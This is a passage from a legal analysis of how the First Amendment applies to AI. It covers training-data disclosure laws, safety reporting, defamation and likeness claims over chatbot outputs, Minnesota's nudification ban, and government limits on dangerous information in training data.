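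- Large companies must report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court called this commercial speech, compared it to a product warning, and found that it probably survives intermediate scrutiny.
- They would also have had to report gases from sources they do not control, such as suppliers. The court found this too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech, and it probably fails strict scrutiny.
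- A second law would have made companies publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court thought this compelled opinions on a contested policy question, and that the whole law is probably unconstitutional.

Most of AB 2013's topics resemble the first group. A developer knows where it got its data, how much it has and when it collected the data. It can answer the question about "sources or owners" by naming the sources, without identifying the millions of people who wrote the posts. The panel also applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been proper, so the judges in xAI's case could do the same.

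The climate ruling helps California less on evidence. The court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, while nobody has yet measured whether dataset summaries change what people buy. But that ruling and Bernal's were both preliminary, and California can gather evidence before a trial.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The Supreme Court may change the rules first. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report how they set prices, treating the reports as commercial speech. The manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to review that decision in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists the questions as whether a state may compel reports under intermediate scrutiny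 merely to correct an imbalance of information about a product, and whether companies in heavily regulated industries can expect to keep trade secrets at all. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that the justices have asked the federal government whether they should take the case.

### Facts about other people

New York City tried to compel companies to disclose data itself rather than a summary. When someone orders dinner through DoorDash, the restaurant normally sees only a first name, a last initial and the order. DoorDash keeps the rest of the customer's data and uses it to advertise, sometimes for competing restaurants. Its standard contract states that customer data "belongs to DoorDash". In 2021 the city required delivery platforms to send restaurants, on request, each customer's full name, telephone number, email address, delivery address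 and order contents. The platforms had to send the data at least monthly, in a machine-readable format.

DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats sued, and they won in the Second Circuit on August 5, 2026, in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York*. Judge Richard Wesley held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the customer data were "facts about third parties who use Marketplace", DoorDash's ordering service, and not facts about the service itself. The city had argued that access to customers is what the platforms sell. Wesley replied that a statement about such a service might give the size of the customer base or the expected number of orders, but not the customers' telephone numbers. He added that a calorie count helps a diner decide what to eat, whereas the customer list would help a restaurant send advertisements.

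The law therefore had to pass at least intermediate scrutiny. Wesley assumed that the city's interest in helping restaurants was substantial and that the law advanced it, but found two faults in the law's design. First, it presumed every customer's consent. Uber Eats already shared some customers' data with restaurants, but only if the customers opted in, and platforms had proposed an opt-in rule to the City Council. The city objected that an opt-in rule would produce less data. Wesley answered that the data were themselves the compelled speech, so any milder rule would produce less of it, and that the city had offered no evidence that it needed more.

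The second fault was that a customer's refusal covered only one order and had to be repeated for the next. Lasting refusals would have denied restaurants only the data of people who had already declined, and the city could not explain why they would not have been enough. Wesley did not decide whether a law with that change would survive.

The telephone cases took the opposite view of opt-in rules. In *U.S. West*, the company wanted to use its records and the government restricted it, so requiring consent was the heavier burden on speech. In New York, the government wanted the companies to disclose their records and the companies wanted to withhold them, so requiring consent was the lighter burden. Customer privacy supported the government's position in the first case and the companies' position in the second. Judges who say they are protecting speech may therefore protect or weaken privacy,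 depending on whether the data holder wants to withhold the data or use it.

Judge Michael Park agreed with the ruling but wrote separately about what he called a deeper problem. The city wanted to help one industry at another's expense, and he did not think such economic favoritism could ever be a substantial interest. He would look to history, which includes many compelled disclosures that prevent deception or protect health. His approach fits awkwardly with federal law, which since 1996 has required telephone companies to give their subscribers' listings to publishers of competing directories on reasonable terms. Few people regard that requirement as censorship, though Congress adopted it to help competition, five years after *Feist*.

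On appeal, the city also did not dispute that its law regulated speech. It could have argued that transferring customer files between two businesses is trade in a commodity, as New Hampshire successfully argued about pharmacy records. That argument would have been difficult in the Second Circuit, which had struck down Vermont's limits on such records before the Supreme Court did in *Sorrell*. Because the city conceded the point, the decision does not settle whether a customer list is speech, and a city in another circuit could still argue that it is not.

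### Summaries, full lists and shared data

The two cases suggest that a law requiring developers to hand over a dataset is harder to defend than one requiring them to describe it. A summary like California's describes the developer's own product, so the state has a fair argument that *Zauderer* applies and a reasonable chance of winning even under *Central Hudson*.

If California went further and required a public list of every web page, photograph and record in the five collections, the list would still describe the product, and artists and publishers would find it far more useful than a summary. But the developer could argue that people don't need a billion web addresses to choose a chatbot, so the state could not rely on the interest that persuaded Bernal. The state would have to defend the list as a way of enforcing copyright, and a court can do that more narrowly by ordering a developer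 to search its records for one illustrator's drawings. The trade secret claim would also be stronger, because the exact mix of sources is closer to a recipe than to a list of ingredients.

For some collections, a complete list would publish facts that other laws try to keep private. For example, listing the home addresses in the second collection would reproduce the collection. A court that followed the *DoorDash* ruling would treat the list as information about third parties and refuse to apply *Zauderer*, and New Jersey might sue the developer for complying with the disclosure rule.

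A duty to share datasets with competitors or researchers comes closest to New York's law. Supporters can say that a few companies hold data that nobody else could now afford to gather, and that sharing would let smaller developers compete. Under Park's reasoning, that purpose is what makes the duty invalid. Wesley's reasoning would still let the state win if it brought evidence, left out people who had not agreed, and demanded no more than researchers needed. A duty to share the fifth collection, the virus genomes, would be easier to defend on consent because the collection identifies no customers. But if the developer had added its own private measurements, taking them for a rival's benefit would invite a claim for payment under *Monsanto*.

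A legislature that mainly wants to check developers' honesty could have them report to a regulator in confidence. The law would still face First Amendment review, as Oregon's did even though its reports also went to an agency, but developers would not have to address their customers and could keep their secrets.

A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure standards for large models, covering where the training data came from, how the developer trained the model and whether it collects users' data. As Sokhansanj and Arnold describe it, the bill would require mostly factual disclosures, which makes it more like AB 2013 than like the laws that failed. They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed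 issue.

### Safety reports

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) follows only some of that advice. The 2025 law covers companies that build the most powerful models. The largest companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill dozens of people. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, though they may remove trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements.

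Companies could challenge such laws using three Ninth Circuit precedents. The court rejected requirements to report on social media moderation, risks to children and financial risks from climate change, each time because companies had to give opinions on a disputed subject. People also dispute how likely an AI model is to cause a disaster, and a forecast of that risk is not a fact like the size of a dataset. If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. It would then have to explain why it could not test models itself or regulate dangerous conduct directly.

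California can defend SB 53 on several grounds. The social media reports concerned what other people say, and the climate reports concerned future weather and laws around the world. SB 53 requires a manufacturer to report on the dangers of its own product, as drug regulators have for decades. The company reaches its own conclusion and may say the danger is tiny. Much of the duty is to publish a policy and follow it, and the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. xAI published a safety framework on December 30, 2025, the same day as its short summary of training data.

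The state's position is therefore strongest on the parts of SB 53 that require a company to report what it did, such as which tests it ran, whether outsiders took part and what the results were. It is weaker where a company must judge how serious a risk is or whether its precautions are adequate. After the climate ruling, a company suing over the law would probably challenge those requirements first.

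## What may the law forbid a model to say?

Some laws restrict what a model produces, often to give people control over true facts about their past, falsehoods about them, or imitations of their face or voice. Courts have not settled whether a model's outputs are speech. Even if they are, a developer can still be liable for defaming someone or selling a copy of their voice. Laws against a particular injury to an identifiable person have done better in court than laws that restrict content about a subject such as elections. A suit over a Minnesota law will test whether a state can ban a type of tool.

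### Are a model's answers speech?

A chatbot has no rights of its own, so a First Amendment challenge to a restriction on its answers must rest on someone else's rights. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson found the developer's claim to protection plausible but uncertain. A developer shapes the answers by choosing training data and correcting the model. But companies also shape their own speech by hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment doesn't protect every personnel decision.

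They relied more on the rights of the people who read the answers. The Supreme Court protected an American's right to receive the *Peking Review*, regardless of its foreign publisher's rights, and readers have a right to read Aristotle, although the dead have no constitutional rights. Users also have rights as speakers, because they edit and publish what a chatbot writes for them. Several appeals courts protect people who record the police in public for a similar reason, because they can use the recordings in later speech.

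Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik argued in 2023 that the right to listen covers only what humans communicate, because only humans enjoy freedom. They also feared that protecting outputs would give AI companies "free rein" to collect personal information as raw material for speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, quote that warning and argue that developers do not intend a general-purpose model to convey any particular message. They point out that Google tells users Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views, and that doorbells and smoke detectors also convey information without First Amendment protection. Salib also thinks that no protected speaker communicates through the outputs.

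The skeptics can fairly answer the Aristotle example by noting that he meant what he wrote, so a reader who wants his books wants a person's message. Volokh and colleagues reply that a video camera doesn't mean anything by its footage, but the footage is still valuable to the person who shows it to others. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, adds that the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games, even though players' choices determine what happens on the screen.

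EFF also points out that if the argument from intent left outputs unprotected, the government might ban chatbots that criticize the administration. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) avoids this problem by asking whether a restriction affects human speakers or listeners. If it does, courts can apply their usual distinctions between laws based on viewpoint, laws based on subject and neutral laws. This seems better than searching for an author, and it leaves room to regulate because Sunstein's question only determines whether a court reviews the law at all.

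The first prominent case ended without settling whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let the company assert its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech (Payne 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). Conway thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She let the product liability claims continue insofar as they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed.

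*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the judge's doubt that chatbot output is speech clearly wrong, because stringing words together is speaking. It also suggests that the company relied on listeners' rights because calling itself the publisher of a chatbot's words would make it easier to sue for defamation. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

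*Garcia* concerned harm from what a chatbot said to its user. *The Listener's First Amendment* distinguishes such suits from those over what a chatbot says about someone else. In the second kind, the person objecting may never have used the chatbot, and the user may welcome the answer.

### True facts about a person

Suppose a state orders AI companies to stop their models from mentioning anyone's criminal conviction after ten years. One developer's first collection of data includes a news report that a building contractor defrauded his customers in 2009. A newspaper could still print the conviction, because *Cox* protects the publication of facts from open court records. If courts protect outputs for the sake of readers, the developer should also win a challenge to the order, because a homeowner about to hire the contractor would lose the same information whether the state restricted the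 newspaper or the chatbot.

American courts have resisted even milder attempts to limit access to true information about a person's past. Connecticut law treats a person whose charges were dropped as never having been arrested. Lorraine Martin relied on it to sue newspapers that left accurate stories about her arrest online. In *Martin v. Hearst* (2015), the Second Circuit ruled against her because the statute changed her legal status without making the stories false.

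The best argument for a duty to suppress facts is that a chatbot can compile them. Someone's old conviction, divorce and bankruptcy may sit in three courthouses where few people would look, but a chatbot can put them in one paragraph. The Supreme Court gave weight to this concern in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record from a journalist although the separate entries were public somewhere. In that case, as in *United Reporting*, the government was refusing to release its own file. A state that silences a company that lawfully holds the facts is subject to the *Daily Mail* rule. The state would have its best chance with facts of no public significance, such as an ordinary person's illness, because a court might then follow *Trans Union* and apply intermediate scrutiny.

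The older privacy tort may not help plaintiffs much, because it generally requires "publicity", meaning disclosure to the public at large, and a chatbot discloses a fact to one user at a time. A plaintiff could argue that a model that will disclose a fact to anyone who asks has made it public, much as a searchable database does under New Jersey's law on officials' addresses.

A legislature might require a developer to make the model unlearn the fact as well as stop the model from stating it. The developer could retrain without the records or adjust the weights until the model stops producing the fact. Adjusting the weights can damage the model's related knowledge, and a determined user may still get the fact out. A duty to unlearn can therefore restrict more lawful speech than a ban on stating the fact, while protecting the person less reliably. The duty would be easier to defend if the fact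 came from the user's own chats and the developer had promised to keep them confidential. A court could then treat the duty as enforcing a promise, as in *Cohen*.

### False statements about real people

To win a defamation suit, a person must prove that the defendant told someone else a damaging falsehood about them and was at fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Private people usually need to prove only negligence. Since a model has no state of mind a court can examine, the court looks at what the company's employees knew and how careful they were.

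*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) applied these rules. Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. It falsely reported that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon established that the answer was false and never published it. Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia state court, ruled for OpenAI for three reasons:

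- Nobody in Riehl's position would reasonably have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, and he had the real complaint.
- OpenAI was not at fault. Walters was a public figure and could not show that anyone at the company knew about the falsehood. He also failed to prove negligence, because he had no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done.
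- Walters conceded that he had lost nothing.

*Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (Davis+Gilbert, 2025) says the Georgia ruling suggested that outputs could be expressive speech, a question Conway left open. Whether the outputs were protected wouldn't have decided the case. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) explains that a court can still hold someone liable for a protected kind of communication when its content, such as a defamatory falsehood, falls outside the First Amendment.

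The first reason protects developers less than it seems to. A newspaper cannot escape a libel suit by printing a notice that its articles may contain mistakes. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant has no legal complaint to check the answer against, and may well believe it.

Fault will probably decide more cases. A developer can know that its model makes mistakes without knowing that a particular sentence is false, and this protects it until somebody complains. Volokh has therefore proposed that a company could become liable if it learns of a specific falsehood and does not take reasonable steps to block it. A suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, would have tested this proposal. He alleged that Meta's chatbot kept linking him to the January 6 riot at the Capitol after he had told the company that he wasn't there. Meta settled in August 2025. Wolf River Electric,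 a Minnesota solar company, is instead suing Google over an AI search summary that falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says that customers then canceled contracts. If a court treats it as a private figure, the company can win damages for those losses by proving negligence, and it has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked.

Online services have usually avoided defamation suits over users' posts because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects them from liability for information someone else provided. Lawfare reports that no court has decided whether the law covers chatbot output, and that the legislators who wrote the law have said it should not. A model writes a new sentence in response to a question, so the company that runs it will struggle to name anyone else who provided that sentence.

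Liability after notice restricts little valuable speech if the developer blocks only the false sentence. But the developer may find it easier to block the person's name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT would break off when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because the chatbot said he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually helped expose the bribery, and blocking his name also kept ChatGPT from saying so. A court order limited to the false statement would leave more true information available than a private settlement without that limit.

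### Imitated faces and voices

The law treats a person's likeness as property more openly than it does facts about the person. The term "right of publicity" comes from *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a Second Circuit case about baseball cards. Haelan, a chewing gum company, had exclusive contracts with players for the use of their photographs, and Topps persuaded some of them to let it use their pictures too. The court held that a player could grant an exclusive right in his photograph and that Haelan could enforce it against Topps. Unlike a privacy claim, which compensates for hurt feelings, this right can be sold, and its owner can sue for its market value. In many states, heirs can inherit it.

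The right extends to voices in some states. Copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from making a new recording that sounds like it. When Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her, and in 1988 the Ninth Circuit let Midler sue. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue state-law claims against Lovo, an AI company they accuse of selling clones of their voices.

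These rights don't stop anyone from reporting facts. A newspaper can report everything Midler did without copying her voice, and the Supreme Court upheld Hugo Zacchini's claim while leaving reporters free to describe his cannon act. The right can still suppress art and criticism, so courts have limited it. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), about T-shirts with a drawing of the Three Stooges, California's highest court asked whether the artist had added enough to make the picture more than an imitation of the celebrity, and found that he hadn't. Under this test, a cloned voice that simply sings love songs would have a weak defense, though satire would strengthen it.

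Legislators have added new laws for AI imitations, with mixed results in court.

| Law | What it targets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Unauthorized use of a voice or likeness, and tools made mainly for that | Took effect July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act (federal bill) | Unauthorized digital replicas, and products designed mainly to make them | Reintroduced April 2025; lapses in early January 2027 unless passed |
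| California's AB 2839 | Deceptive fakes about candidates and elections | Struck down August 2025 under the First Amendment |
| California's AB 2655 | Large platforms that fail to block or label election fakes | Struck down August 2025 under Section 230 |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law | Spreading a fake close to an election without the depicted person's consent | Appeals court refused to block it, February 2026 |
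| Minnesota's nudification ban | Letting users undress real people in images | On hold since October 2, 2026 |

Tennessee had protected names and likenesses as property since 1984, partly to settle who controlled Elvis Presley's image after his death. The ELVIS Act added voices, including simulated ones. It also makes companies liable for offering software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. That provision covers a website selling clones of named singers, but probably not a general chatbot that can be prompted to imitate one. The act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

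The NO FAKES Act would create a similar national right, which could last up to 70 years after death. A living person could license the right but not sell it outright. The bill covers only highly realistic replicas and has exceptions for news, documentaries and parody. It would also require platforms to remove replicas after a complaint, and free speech advocates worry that platforms may remove lawful parodies too, to avoid liability. *Zacchini* is a good precedent for such a right, at least against copies that replace a performer's paid work. The case for continuing the right for 70 years after death is weaker, because the performer no longer needs an incentive to perform.

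California's AB 2839 failed because it restricted more than copying someone's voice for gain. Christopher Kohls made a mock campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and AB 2839 soon let people sue over materially deceptive election content. Parodies had to carry a label as large as the biggest text on the screen, which could cover much of a small video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He thought counterspeech and existing remedies such as defamation suits would do less damage to political debate. He struck down the other law, AB 2655, because Section 230 bars states from holding platforms liable for their users' posts.

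Kohls has had less success against Minnesota's election deepfake law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints the law's text, which covers the 90 days before an election and requires that the speaker know, or should know, that the item is fake. In February, the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and neighboring states, refused to block the law while the case continues. The court did not rule that the law is valid, and the subject remains risky for legislatures because officials have an obvious interest in suppressing videos that mock them.

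### Minnesota's ban on undressing tools

*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei 2026) finds that states across the political spectrum are passing laws against AI pornography and AI political falsehoods. Minnesota went beyond punishing people who make or share fake nude images. Its 2026 law, which only one legislator voted against, bars websites and software developers from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. The law defines this as adding an intimate body part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that individual. Penalties run up to $500,000.

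xAI, whose image generator is called Grok Imagine, sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. MLex's *xAI sues Minnesota over state law barring deepfake nude images* (2026) quotes its complaint that the law is "content-based and vastly overinclusive", since it covers non-sexual and consensual images. News From The States describes one example from the complaint, an AI-generated picture posted by President Trump of himself and cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. xAI argues that their bare chests could count as intimate parts. The Justice Department backed the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

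The Minnesota Attorney General's Office offers several defenses in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026). It argues that the law regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature, and cites the Third Circuit's ruling on gun files. It also argues that xAI only makes the tool, so any speech belongs to its users, and that xAI can't assert those users' rights because it forbids them to do what the law prohibits. Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights, but those users wanted the chatbot's answers, whereas xAI has sued a user over sexualized images. The state is less convincing about xAI's own rights, because a printing press is also a tool, and a court would still ask what a feature of the press prints before letting a state ban that feature.

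The law also exempts services that require technical skill to use. The exemption supports the state's claim that it is regulating automation, since a skilled editor may still make the same picture by hand. But it also makes the law look less like a protection for the person in the picture, much as Florida's ban on naming rape victims looked weaker because it applied only to the mass media. The state can answer that there were never enough skilled editors to make as many images as are being made now.

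The courts have not yet decided between these arguments. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit paused the law during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

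The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a narrower law in *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which a man had used his former girlfriend's passwords to get sexual images of her and then shared them. The court applied strict scrutiny, and the statute survived because it covered only intentional sharing of private sexual images without consent, with exceptions for purposes such as reporting crimes. The state's brief cites the case to show that the First Amendment does not protect such images, but the court did not assume that. The Eighth Circuit reasoned similarly to the Minnesota court in 2014, when it upheld a conviction for putting a real child's face on a sexual image of adults.

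The federal Take It Down Act (2025) follows the same pattern for AI fakes of adults. It punishes someone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publication causes harm or is meant to. These elements limit what the government can punish and tie the punishment to a victim's injury. A ban on a tool has no such elements, so it applies before anyone is hurt and even if the person pictured consented.

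Supporters of Minnesota's approach have a serious reason for regulating the tool. Victims often cannot find out who made an image, and punishing that person afterward does not erase it. Only the company can stop the image from being made. Minnesota could keep that advantage and answer most of xAI's examples by limiting the ban to sexual images made without consent and excusing companies that take reasonable precautions. xAI says Grok Imagine already has "rigorous protections" against such images, so it would have little reason to call that law a burden on its speech.

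## Can the government keep dangerous information out of training data?

A developer can block a model's dangerous answers, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a skilled user may still get it out. Some scientists and officials would rather stop the model from learning it. The government's only argument is that certain facts could help someone kill a great many people, and nobody in these disputes claims to own the information. Congress accepted that argument for nuclear weapons, and one federal judge relied on it to block a magazine article. Biology and AI research have no similar law. The government can do a good deal in those fields through its own databases and grants, but a ban on private people who already hold the information would be much harder to defend.

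### Knowledge that is secret from the start

Officials usually make information secret by deciding to classify it, but some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone creates it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. The definition applies no matter who created the data, so a physicist who works out a weapon design at home from library books has created a secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government can also ask a judge to stop the disclosure in advance.

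Read literally, the definition would also cover a weapon design that a model produced after training on ordinary physics papers.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no security clearance, and the magazine argued that he had used only public information. The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that a writer can create a secret by combining public facts. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal trial court for western Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts.

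Warren's order was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The magazine relied on *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that case was different because the history was at least three years old, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute specifically forbade the publication. He compared Morland's article to a report of troop movements in wartime. The Supreme Court had said in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government could prevent such reports.

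Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, because that takes a large industry, but he thought it might save a medium-sized nation some time. He based his decision on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, though a later court could correct the error, while wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war.

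This reasoning goes too far, because it lets the government win whenever the feared harm is terrible enough, however unlikely it is. Volokh's 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* questions whether the danger was serious even in Morland's case, since a country with the industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably had scientists who could work out the design. Warren also accepted the government's argument about combining public facts, after finding concepts in the article that he could not find already in print. That argument could matter for AI, because models are good at combining scattered facts.

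The case ended without a ruling on appeal. In a second opinion, Warren rejected the magazine's argument that the secret was out. Then a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The article appeared that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. A trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would let the government suppress a private person's born secret.

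Courts also lack a settled test for such orders. The requirement that the government prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation came from two justices in the Pentagon Papers case, as Warren noted. Lawyers often state it as the rule, and Mark and Scher treat it as the Supreme Court's standard.

### Patents and exports

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". The applicant can ask the government for compensation. The act is easier to defend than the born-secret rule because it affects patent applicants, and a scientist who would rather publish can skip the application. The act gives the government no power over a developer that collects virus genomes without applying for a patent.

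Export controls require a license before someone sends certain goods, software or technical data abroad. Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules over his encryption program, and the first judge in his case found the licensing requirement to be a prior restraint. But in 2008 a federal judge in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code is speech. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit had already read the rules on technical data to cover only information closely tied to weapons. If the information also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew or had reason to know of the forbidden use.

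American export rules generally exempt published information, so they do not cover genomes in an open database. Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) notes that in January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments to keep rival countries from generating valuable biological datasets. It recommends that the department consider controls on some of the data too. Restricting instruments raises no speech question, and requiring a license to sell a private dataset to a foreign laboratory is also fairly easy to defend, as a rule about a transaction. But requiring a license to post the same data on a public website would be a prior restraint, much like the one in Bernstein's case.

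### Speech that helps criminals

Congress has also restricted dangerous information based on the speaker's state of mind. Federal law forbids teaching anyone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to make one, with the intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence. It also forbids giving such information to a person while "knowing that such person intends" to use it that way, as quoted in Volokh's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*. A chemistry professor can therefore write a textbook without breaking this law, and a developer can usually train a model, because the developer does not intend a crime and does not know which users might commit one. The intent and knowledge requirements make the law easy to defend under the First Amendment, but they also make it nearly useless for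 controlling training data.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) gives regulators stronger support. A human rights group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organizations, one in Turkey and one in Sri Lanka, to settle disputes through law. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could forbid this as "material support". It accepted that the ban restricted speech because of its content, but deferred to the government's view that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence. Mark and Scher point out that the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They would extend the reasoning to a developer that openly releases a dangerous model, because the model could give terrorists expertise they lack.

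The comparison fits the size of the danger but not the audience. The Court stressed that the law covered only speech directed to terrorist groups or coordinated with them, and left everyone free to speak independently. A scientist who posts data for the whole world is speaking independently.

Volokh asked in 2005 when the government may restrict speech that helps people commit crimes, whatever the speaker wants. He would allow it if:

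- the speaker tells a few people who he knows are likely to use the information for a crime;
- the information has almost no lawful use, such as someone's computer password;
- the information could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

Only the third exception bears on training data. Volokh would apply it even to private scientists who never promised the government anything, but only for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. He admits that the exception would have drawbacks. A 2001 virus paper, for instance, usefully warned governments of a threat but also made it worse, and open research may help defenders more than attackers. He prefers a high threshold to calling the speech "conduct" or giving scientific speech less protection, because judges could use either approach to restrict much less dangerous material.

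Volokh would not ask judges to estimate how likely an attack is, because nobody can do so reliably. This leaves his exception open to some of the same criticism as Warren's reasoning. But he would require that the speech substantially help the criminal, and he recognizes that a ban achieves little if the same information is easy to find elsewhere. Warren gave less weight to that last point, which proved important within months, when the *Press Connection* published similar information.

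### Proposals for pathogen data

The Federation of American Scientists warned Warren in 1979 that genetic engineering might one day produce the same conflict. Yet biology still has nothing like Restricted Data. According to the Belfer Center, no federal framework covers the risks of biological training data, and GenBank, the government's main collection of genetic sequences, is open to everyone. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires researchers to apply for access to sensitive human genetic records, partly to protect patients' privacy.

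Some evidence suggests that controls on data would affect what models can do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains that two biological models were noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when trained without virus data. The paper proposes five levels of access. Most biological data would stay at the lowest level, without restrictions. At higher levels, researchers would have to register, then prove their identity, then get approval for each use. For the most sensitive data, they would work inside a secure computing system and could take out only checked results.

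An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to all scientists, including those without federal grants, but only to newly created data. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related proposal in *Science*, recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions and keep almost all other data open. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, also recommends managed access, partly because American biological data sit in separate collections that do not work together.

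Even supporters have not agreed on how much data to cover. Jaime Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, says it is still unclear whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the assumption behind their levels needs testing, because some models have made useful predictions from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect.

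*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a practical objection. Scientists posted the coronavirus genome in January 2020, and vaccine makers started work from it. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. That partly answers the objection, but officials would first have to recognize the outbreak, and scientists might need earlier data on related viruses that had never caused one.

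### Databases, grants and promises

The government has the most freedom to restrict access to its own files. In *United Reporting*, the Supreme Court let California withhold arrested people's addresses from companies that wanted to use them for sales, and the same reasoning lets NIH require people to register for access to new sequences in GenBank. NIH could choose among applicants by their security precautions, which have nothing to do with viewpoint, but it should not choose by what they plan to say.

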